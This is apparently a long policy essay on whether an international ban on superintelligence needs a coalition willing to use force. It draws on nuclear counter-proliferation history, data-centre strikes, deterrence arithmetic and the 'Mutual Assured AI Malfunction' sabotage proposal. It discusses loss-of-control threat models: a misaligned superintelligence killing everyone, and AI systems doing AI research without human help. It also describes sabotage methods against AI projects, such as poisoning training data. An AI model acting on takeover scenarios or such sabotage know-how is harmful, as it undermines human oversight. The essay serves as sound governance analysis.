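The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963 John F. Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would join in stopping the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that an attack would carry large risks for a temporary gain, because China could rebuild. That September Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

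The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified files to show how poor American intelligence on China's programme was. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which they had thought China was not yet producing. A raid on the suspected plutonium plant at Baotou would have left the uranium enrichment running.

China's arsenal did not lead to the disasters that some of Kennedy's advisers feared. Richard Nixon visited Beijing within eight years of the test, and China joined the NPT in 1992. This reflects well on Johnson's decision, though he could not have known that relations would improve.

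In the spring of 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The plutonium in them, once extracted, would be enough for five or six bombs. The Pentagon prepared a plan to destroy the site and was confident that it would work. But commanders estimated that a war on the peninsula would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days, and Seoul was within range of North Korean artillery. President Bill Clinton chose instead to seek sanctions and send reinforcements. Before either step took effect, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where North Korea offered to freeze its programme.

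The resulting agreement kept the reactor shut, under inspection, for eight years. It collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test four years later. Eight years compares well with the delays claimed for most bombing raids, but the agreement only delayed the programme, and North Korea now has dozens of warheads.

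Both countries could have done great damage in retaliation for an attack before they had tested a weapon. A nuclear-armed great power that openly left an AI ban would be far more like them than like Syria in 2007, and it could do much worse damage.

### What the comparisons can establish

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps built a dataset of every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) compares pairs of states year by year and finds that an attack, or serious plans for one, was more likely when the two states had fought each other before, when the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic, or when their foreign policies diverged. Unusually, the study counts attacks that governments planned and then dropped, such as the American plans against China.

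In a companion article, *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann examine what the attacks achieved, going back to the Allied raids on German heavy water supplies in Norway during the Second World War. They find that some attacks delayed the target's programme and others made little difference.

No statistical method can do much better, because governments choose their targets. They tend to bomb programmes they can find and destroy without suffering terrible retaliation. Syria's reactor, for example, was a single building with no air defences beside it, and Israel studied it thoroughly before attacking. This selection makes bombing look more effective than it would be against a programme chosen at random. But governments also bomb the programmes that frighten them most, whose owners may be the most determined to continue. That biases the evidence in the opposite direction, and nobody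 knows which bias is larger.

Successful threats distort the record too. When a government gives up a programme because it fears an attack, as Assad partly did in 2013, the case does not appear in a list of attacks. Researchers who want to measure a delay have to estimate when the target would have had a bomb if nobody had attacked it. They have argued about this estimate for Osirak for more than forty years, even with access to captured archives and the scientists themselves. The evidence from a few raids and two long wars cannot establish a success rate. It supports modest conclusions, mainly that destroying buildings does not by itself end a programme and that losing inspectors is a serious setback.

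### Data centres as targets

Moffet and Travers describe Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026 as probably the first direct military attack on a large American cloud company. Amazon told customers to back up critical data and move their work to its data centres in other regions. Tehran has fifteen data centres, and it is unclear which of them American and Israeli forces hit in response.

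Data centres proved easy to hit. Iran reached Amazon's sites with drones, while Fordow required the largest conventional bombs in the American arsenal. A data centre is also safer to bomb than an enrichment plant, because AI chips pose no hazard comparable to toxic uranium compounds. Those compounds were the main concern of IAEA head Rafael Grossi inside the damaged plant at Natanz, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*.

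But the attacker has the same weakness. Moffet and Travers note that 45% of the world's more than 12,000 data centres are in the United States. A coalition that bombed another country's AI cluster would invite attacks on its own cloud companies' sites, including those in allied countries that had no part in the decision.

We can learn little from the Gulf attacks about how far a strike would set back a forbidden project, since Amazon's customers were mostly running ordinary services and the extent of the damage remains unclear. Amazon's advice does point to the main difficulty, which is that a developer can keep copies of a half-trained model on several continents, as nobody can with a stock of uranium. A fire in Strasbourg in 2021 destroyed a French company's data centre and took 3.6 million web pages offline, but customers with copies elsewhere could restore theirs.

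The formula for training times gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose that a million H100 chips are halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, with less than 12 days left. A strike destroys all of them, but the developer has a saved copy and another 100,000 chips at a secret site. Those chips could finish the run in

t = (5 × 10²⁶) / (100,000 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5) ≈ 10 million seconds

or about 117 days. The attacker has gained three and a half months by destroying 91% of the hardware. That would be valuable if it used the time to find the second site, and nearly worthless if it did not know that the site existed.

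Iran can make its own centrifuges, but few countries can make advanced AI chips. A small state that lost its only cluster might therefore be unable to replace it while an embargo held, and a strike could then end the project, as the 2007 raid apparently ended Syria's. China, however, could replace at least part of its losses from its own factories.

The reaction to Osirak is the more worrying precedent. A government whose openly declared AI centre was bombed could take over the company's work, bring its researchers into a military programme and spread the remaining chips among small underground sites that would be hard to find. If the bombing also drove out inspectors who had been counting a stock of 20,000 chips, 1,000 missing chips (5%) would be enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in just over three weeks.

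## Whether a ban needs a coalition willing to use force

In January 1961, while negotiators were arguing about how to detect secret nuclear tests, the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs* what governments would do after they caught a state breaking an arms control agreement. He thought the negotiators were neglecting this question. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) had already argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

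In *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, Roberts (2001) explains that Iklé distinguished restorative from punitive military responses. A restorative response puts the injured state where it would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming its own tests. This is a weak deterrent, because a cheat gets ahead if undetected and loses little if caught. A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off, but the punishing state has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

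A restorative response to a superintelligence project would be a second superintelligence project, which would defeat the purpose of a ban. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He doubted that sanctions would be viable without military measures, by which he mainly meant rearmament. Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence go much further and want its members to be ready to attack.

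### The argument for a coalition

In the *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs. He wanted governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the halt, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He replied that he meant conventional strikes, but that states should carry them out even against a country that threatened nuclear retaliation.

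*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasizes persuasion. It predicts that leaders who understood the danger of superintelligent AI would comply with a ban out of fear for their own lives. But if one country were determined to press ahead, the others might have to use military force.

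MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why threats might not be enough. It describes a scenario in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other is worried enough to hesitate. Some other governments and companies oppose a ban, and a few are so attracted by the prospect of unlimited wealth and power that no threat would stop them, so the coalition would have to defeat their projects.

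Rivalry between states leads to a similar conclusion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that armies want exactly the abilities a moratorium would forbid, so some states would break their promises unless others threatened force. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.)

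The argument for a coalition has four premises:

1. A single successful violation would be catastrophic for everyone.
2. Some state will attempt one, and measures short of force will not stop it.
3. Force would stop it at an acceptable risk.
4. Enough powerful states would be willing to use force together.

The first premise does not depend entirely on human extinction. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether its makers lost control of it or used it to dominate everyone else. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that the leader would get so far ahead. They argue that other states might steal the finished model, and that well-protected nuclear forces might still deter its owner. This reasonably answers the fear of domination, but it does not help with loss of control, because a stolen copy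 would be just as dangerous as the original.

However, the premise concerns a finished superintelligence, and most violations, such as training a model slightly above the treaty's limit, would produce something far less capable. The case for force becomes stronger as a project approaches superintelligence, but by then the coalition has less time to act and may not know how close the project is. Striking earlier is more likely to succeed but also increases the risk of attacking a harmless project.

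The second premise is weak for a small state that has to import its chips, because suppliers can refuse to sell. It is more plausible for a state that already has the chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take nearly eight months to complete 10²⁷ FLOP, the illustrative figure for a superintelligence, and an embargo would not interrupt the run. But foreign companies might own or maintain the chips and be able to shut them down, or the host government might depend on a great power for protection. There may be cases where none of this leverage works and the state has no nuclear weapons, and those are the best candidates for force.

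### A deterrence sum

A threat can stop a violation without anyone carrying it out. Suppose a government would gain *G* from a secret project, and other states would stop the project and inflict a loss *L* if they detected it and acted. If *d* is the chance of detection and *a* is the chance of action after detection, the chance of punishment is *p* = *da*. The threat deters a government that weighs expected gains and losses if

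pL > (1 − p)G, or L > G(1 − p)/p

With an 80% chance of detection and a 50% chance of action, *p* is 40%. The threatened loss then has to exceed 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the gain. Other odds give very different results:

| Chance of detection | Chance of action | Loss must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 1.5 times the gain |
| 100% | 50% | The gain |
| 80% | 100% | A quarter of the gain |
| 100% | 10% | 9 times the gain |

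Perfect inspection would lower the loss needed to deter a violation only from 1.5 times the gain to the gain itself, while certain action would lower it to a quarter of the gain. This supports Iklé's complaint about negotiators who thought only about detection. The calculation also assumes that action stops the project. If other states could punish the violator but not stop it from finishing, it would keep the gain in every case, and the loss would have to exceed *G*/*p*, or 2.5 times the gain.

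The calculation fails for a leader who expects to win everything. Suppose he values his country's survival at 100, so no enemy can take more than 100 from him. At the original odds, the threat deters him only if he values the prize at less than 67. He may value the prize at far more if he thinks superintelligence would bring permanent dominance.

Fear of a rival has a similar effect. If the same leader thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival will cheat and destroy his country, his expected loss from restraint is 50. His own project has a 40% chance of bringing ruinous punishment, so his expected loss from cheating is 40. If success would protect him from the rival, he would do better to cheat even if he had no interest in dominance. Inspections help by reducing his fear of the rival, an effect the table does not show. If they lowered his estimate of the rival's chances from 50% to 10%,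 his expected loss from restraint would fall to 10.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares this problem with nuclear deterrence. In its model, a government considering a surprise nuclear attack will launch one only if the prize is worth at least

V* = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance that the attack disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* is the cost of trying. If π is 10% and *I* is negligible, the prize must be worth at least nine times the damage from retaliation. As π falls towards zero, the required prize grows without limit. A government that waits is also safe, because its own ability to retaliate protects it.

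In the model, the state that comes second in the race for superintelligence loses almost everything, so waiting is no longer safe. No state could retaliate against a winner that dominated all the others. If the winner lost control of its superintelligence, the loser would be ruined too, so staying out of the race would not protect it from that danger. These assumptions are extreme, and a loser with a working nuclear arsenal might do much better than it does in the model. Even if the assumptions are wrong, deterrence fails if a leader believes them.

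Deterrence is also weaker when a government doubts the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a government that sees a 95% chance that superintelligence will bring its maker great wealth and power, and a 5% chance that it will kill everyone. If that government values both the prize and its own survival at 100, a successful project is worth 95 − 5 = 90 to it. At the original odds, other states would have to threaten a loss of 135, which is more than the 100 at which the government values its survival.

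If the leader put the risk of extinction at about one in six, the project would be worth 67, and a threat to the leader's survival would be just enough. At 50%, the project would be worth nothing and no threat would be needed. These values are invented, but they show that a threat can work even if a leader isn't certain of disaster. Moderate fear may be enough if the threat is severe and believable.

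Donald Trump has shown little sign of even moderate fear of AI. When a reporter asked him on 13 September 2026 whether AI needed to slow down, he answered that America was ahead of China and that "Whoever wins AI wins", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the AI industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed.

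Trump's position could still change. He has since created a Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026).

### Whether enough states would fight

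MIRI's essay answers doubts about the fourth premise with examples of rivals that became allies. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia in 481 BC. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and China's Nationalists and Communists interrupted their civil war to resist Japan. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual output. MIRI expects stopping superintelligence to cost much less, so governments should be able to afford it if they take the danger as seriously as they took the war.

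Most of these alliances formed only after the common enemy had attacked. Britain and France negotiated with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, when war with Germany was likely but had not begun, and failed to reach an agreement. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead, and joined the Allies only after Germany invaded it in June 1941. The two Chinese parties made their truce after Japan had held Manchuria for five years. The Greek alliance is a better precedent because it formed the year before the main Persian invasion, but Persia had already attacked Athens in 490 BC and was openly preparing to return.

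A coalition against superintelligence would have to form before an attack, since afterwards might be too late. MIRI accepts that the threat may not yet look clear, external or possible to defeat, but expects it to become clearer. A serious accident might make it clearer, but an accident that frightened one government could persuade another that it needed stronger AI to defend itself.

Roberts also found that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed little in Iraq's, because a distant violator did not threaten them much. A superintelligence would threaten all of them, so a coalition should be easier to assemble if they believed in the threat. But each state would still prefer that another carry out the attack and face the retaliation.

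The coalition's members would also have to believe the evidence. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it linked to chemical weapons, and Roberts notes that the United States never convinced its critics. He also suspects that some governments find it more convenient to dispute American evidence than to act on it. Evidence about AI would be even easier to dispute, since it might consist of electricity use and an intelligence report about what some chips were computing.

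### When the violator has nuclear weapons

The third premise is weakest when applied to a state with nuclear weapons. In August 1969, after clashes on the Soviet-Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites. China then had only a small nuclear arsenal, but the Soviet Union did not attack, and the two countries opened border talks that October.

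Nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit Russian bombers at airfields as far away as Siberia, including aircraft built to carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries were already at war, and the bombers were only part of Russia's arsenal. A government that believed its future depended on its AI project might react more strongly to losing that project.

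The attacker's choice of weapon also matters. In the late 2000s the US Congress refused to pay for conventional warheads on submarine missiles, partly because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. A cyberattack is less likely to be mistaken for a nuclear attack, but it could still provoke nuclear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

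Yudkowsky argues that the coalition should accept some risk of nuclear war because extinction would be worse. Whether a strike on a data centre justifies that risk depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose a project there has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a strike has a 25% chance of ending it for good. The strike then reduces the risk of extinction by five percentage points. If it also carries a 5% chance of nuclear war, the attacker is trading a risk of extinction for an equal risk of a lesser catastrophe. But if the project has only a 2% chance of killing everyone, the same strike reduces the risk of extinction by half a point and still carries a 5% chance of nuclear war. Governments that disagree about the danger could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same data centre.

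This problem is less serious for seven of the nine states with nuclear weapons. Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea cannot make advanced AI chips in large numbers, so supplier states could slow their projects without attacking them. The other two, the United States and China, have the world's leading AI industries and would also have to lead the coalition.

If the United States left the coalition, it would take the largest military and many of the chips with it. Japan, South Korea and most European states depend on American protection and would be very unlikely to join an attack on American data centres. They might withhold chipmaking machines and memory, but this would badly hurt them too and would not stop existing data centres from running. China would have to decide almost alone whether to attack a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

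If China left, the United States could count on more allies and would start with better control over the supply of chips, but it would still face China's nuclear forces and growing domestic chip industry. Whichever country left, the other government would be tempted to start its own project. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

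A coalition led by the United States and China could credibly threaten third countries, but it could not safely force either of those two to stay. Each would have to prefer the ban to a race. The treaty can help by making departure slow and visible, which gives the other side time to bargain before deciding whether to race. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke out might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their proposal instead keeps the chips under inspection so that people can continue using existing AI. This reduces what states give up under the ban, but it would let a violator reach superintelligence much sooner, which makes the threat of force more important.

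### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter each other without a treaty. If one tried to build a superintelligence first, its rivals would sabotage the project rather than accept domination or a loss of control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack and survive. They think MAIM already exists, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect, and that governments only have to recognise it.

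A government would escalate in steps, each giving the other side a chance to stop. Its spies would first follow the work of a rival laboratory. They could then secretly corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, which developers might mistake for ordinary faults. If that did not work, the government could openly launch a cyberattack on the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

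The main trigger for an attack would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They imagine an AI researcher that works a hundred times faster than a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. A government could allow other AI work and attack only when a rival began such a project.

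MAIM depends on both sides remaining vulnerable. The 1972 treaty on missile defence kept the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation, and Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to agree not to fortify their AI projects. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and creating joint off-switches. They hope the standoff would give states a reason to accept verification, but do not expect it to last for decades.

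Critics have doubted that rivals could track each other's AI progress reliably. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed less computing infrastructure than they expected. A government might miss a breakthrough, or attack a large cloud project that posed no danger. Knowing this, each side might strike first for fear of being attacked.

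The trigger is also unclear. Wildeford and Delaney note that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas AI research becomes automated gradually and no single step seems worth a war. A government that waited for a clear start to recursive self-improvement could wait too long. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry it out.

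Sabotage also might not stop a project. In two tabletop exercises that the MIRI essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but halted neither. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND also object that a state that ignores the threat may lose only the project it would have given up by obeying. In the deterrence sum, *L* is then little more than the money already spent. Rivals would have to threaten much more than the data centre to deter a determined government, which would increase the risk of a wider war.

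Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopted MAIM. They argue that agreed inspections and a known series of escalating responses would make war less likely than a secret race. They expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. They also reject the demand for exact limits. American generals have suggested that a severe cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how severe, and no rival has tested that threat.

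They add that sabotage can be useful even if the target continues, because the target would have to spend money and time on protection, and early attacks would show how seriously its rivals took the matter. They accept that only the simplest forms of MAIM would work without new treaties, and that more stable forms would need verification and enforcement.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that an uncontrolled race is dangerous, but less persuasively that sabotage could stop one. Vague threats deter best when the forbidden act is rare and obvious, like blacking out a country's electricity grid. AI research goes on every day, so a vague threat could leave a government unsure whether it had already crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that seeking dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, but under the law on self-defence, an ambition is not an armed attack.

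Supporters of deterrence also have reason to worry about better-protected projects. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers mutual deterrence to a race, but warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only ballistic missiles would be left to stop them. MIRI therefore proposes moving the trigger for intervention back to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. An earlier trigger would give states more time to use milder measures, but it would also forbid much the same activities as MIRI's proposed ban, and so lose MAIM's main attraction for governments that want to keep developing AI.

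### Whether a ban could work without force

If everyone feared superintelligence, a ban would need little enforcement. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Aaron Scher points out that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner and everyone else. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win.

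But North Korea did build them. Fear of the consequences stopped it from using weapons that it could store safely, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence might be dangerous as soon as someone built it. The fear would also have to last. Suppose ten leaders of the main AI powers held office during a ban, and each had an independent 10% chance of dismissing the danger. The chance that at least one would dismiss it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Daley warns that verification cannot create an interest in restraint where none exists. Shared fear could make violations much rarer, but a ban meant to last for decades needs some protection against those that still occur.

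Control of the chip supply offers part of that protection. It may be enough against small states, especially if the treaty limits how many chips they can accumulate before anyone suspects them. Supplier states can refuse a sale on much weaker evidence than they would need for a military strike, and they can reverse the decision if they were wrong. Supply control does not protect against a state that has already bought its chips or can make them.

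A clause that permits force might also weaken the ban, because a government could use it as a pretext to attack an enemy whose computing posed no special danger. The version of the MIRI draft for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* forbids such attacks, but its Executive Council would review a strike only afterwards and could not undo a war that the strike had started.

A clause that lets any party bomb another's territory on "credible evidence" could put off the countries a ban most needs to attract. A parliament in Brazil or Indonesia might willingly promise not to build superintelligence but object to that clause. Staying out would not protect the country from attack, but it would leave the country free to call an attack illegitimate. A hundred reluctant members who could trace chips and report suspicious projects would probably be more useful to the ban than a clause that only a few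 states had the means to use.

Middle powers could start a coalition if the United States and China would not. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* suggests that France, Britain and the European Union form one with open membership and announce deliberately vague thresholds for a response. France has long been vague in this way, refusing to define the "vital interests" that its nuclear weapons protect. Britain also has nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands controls the machines that make advanced chips.

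Middle powers would have little credibility if they threatened to bomb American or Chinese data centres. They are more likely to succeed with inspections, common export rules and shared access to safe computing. European states could supply chipmaking equipment only to buyers that accept limits on large training runs. That would pressure both great powers without a military threat, but only if the Dutch government was willing to face American and Chinese trade retaliation.

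### Whether to state the threat in the treaty

Those who want force in reserve still have to decide whether the treaty should mention it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that governments should make the threat as clear as possible, so that no leader miscalculates. In a speech in January 1950, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson left South Korea out of America's defensive perimeter in the Pacific. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war to stop it. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced North Korea's decision, but a clear commitment might have prevented the invasion.

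Clear threats can cost a state credibility if it doesn't carry them out. In August 2012 Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. When he hesitated to enforce it a year later, his critics argued that other American threats became less believable, even though Syria gave up its declared stockpile. The parties to a treaty that promised force against any superintelligence project would face the same decision about whether to act, possibly against a nuclear power. If they did nothing, their threats against weaker states would become less credible too.

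For decades, the United States has neither promised to defend Taiwan against China nor ruled it out. This ambiguity lets a government judge each case and decide against war without public humiliation. But it works only if the other side knows roughly which act might bring a response, which is fairly easy with an invasion. An AI treaty would have to define the forbidden act precisely, even if it left the response open.

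In the report version of the MIRI draft, the main text is more guarded than Article XII. It refers to escalating to "other means at their disposal" after diplomacy and sanctions. Governments might find this wording easier to accept, but they would soon read Article XII as well.

It would be better to keep the threat outside the treaty. In June 1968, shortly before the NPT opened for signature, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declared that they would seek immediate Security Council action to help any non-nuclear party that faced a nuclear attack or threat. The Council welcomed the declarations in Resolution 255, but the NPT does not mention them, so states could join the treaty without endorsing anyone's military plans.

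An AI ban could follow the same pattern. The treaty would define violations, require inspections and set out sanctions. Separately, its strongest members would declare that they considered a superintelligence project a threat to peace. They could also say they would ask the Security Council for whatever action was necessary, or act within their right of self-defence. Such declarations would be less binding than a treaty clause, and a new government could withdraw them. But they would still warn a potential violator, and a dispute over their legality would not endanger the ban's limits and inspections.
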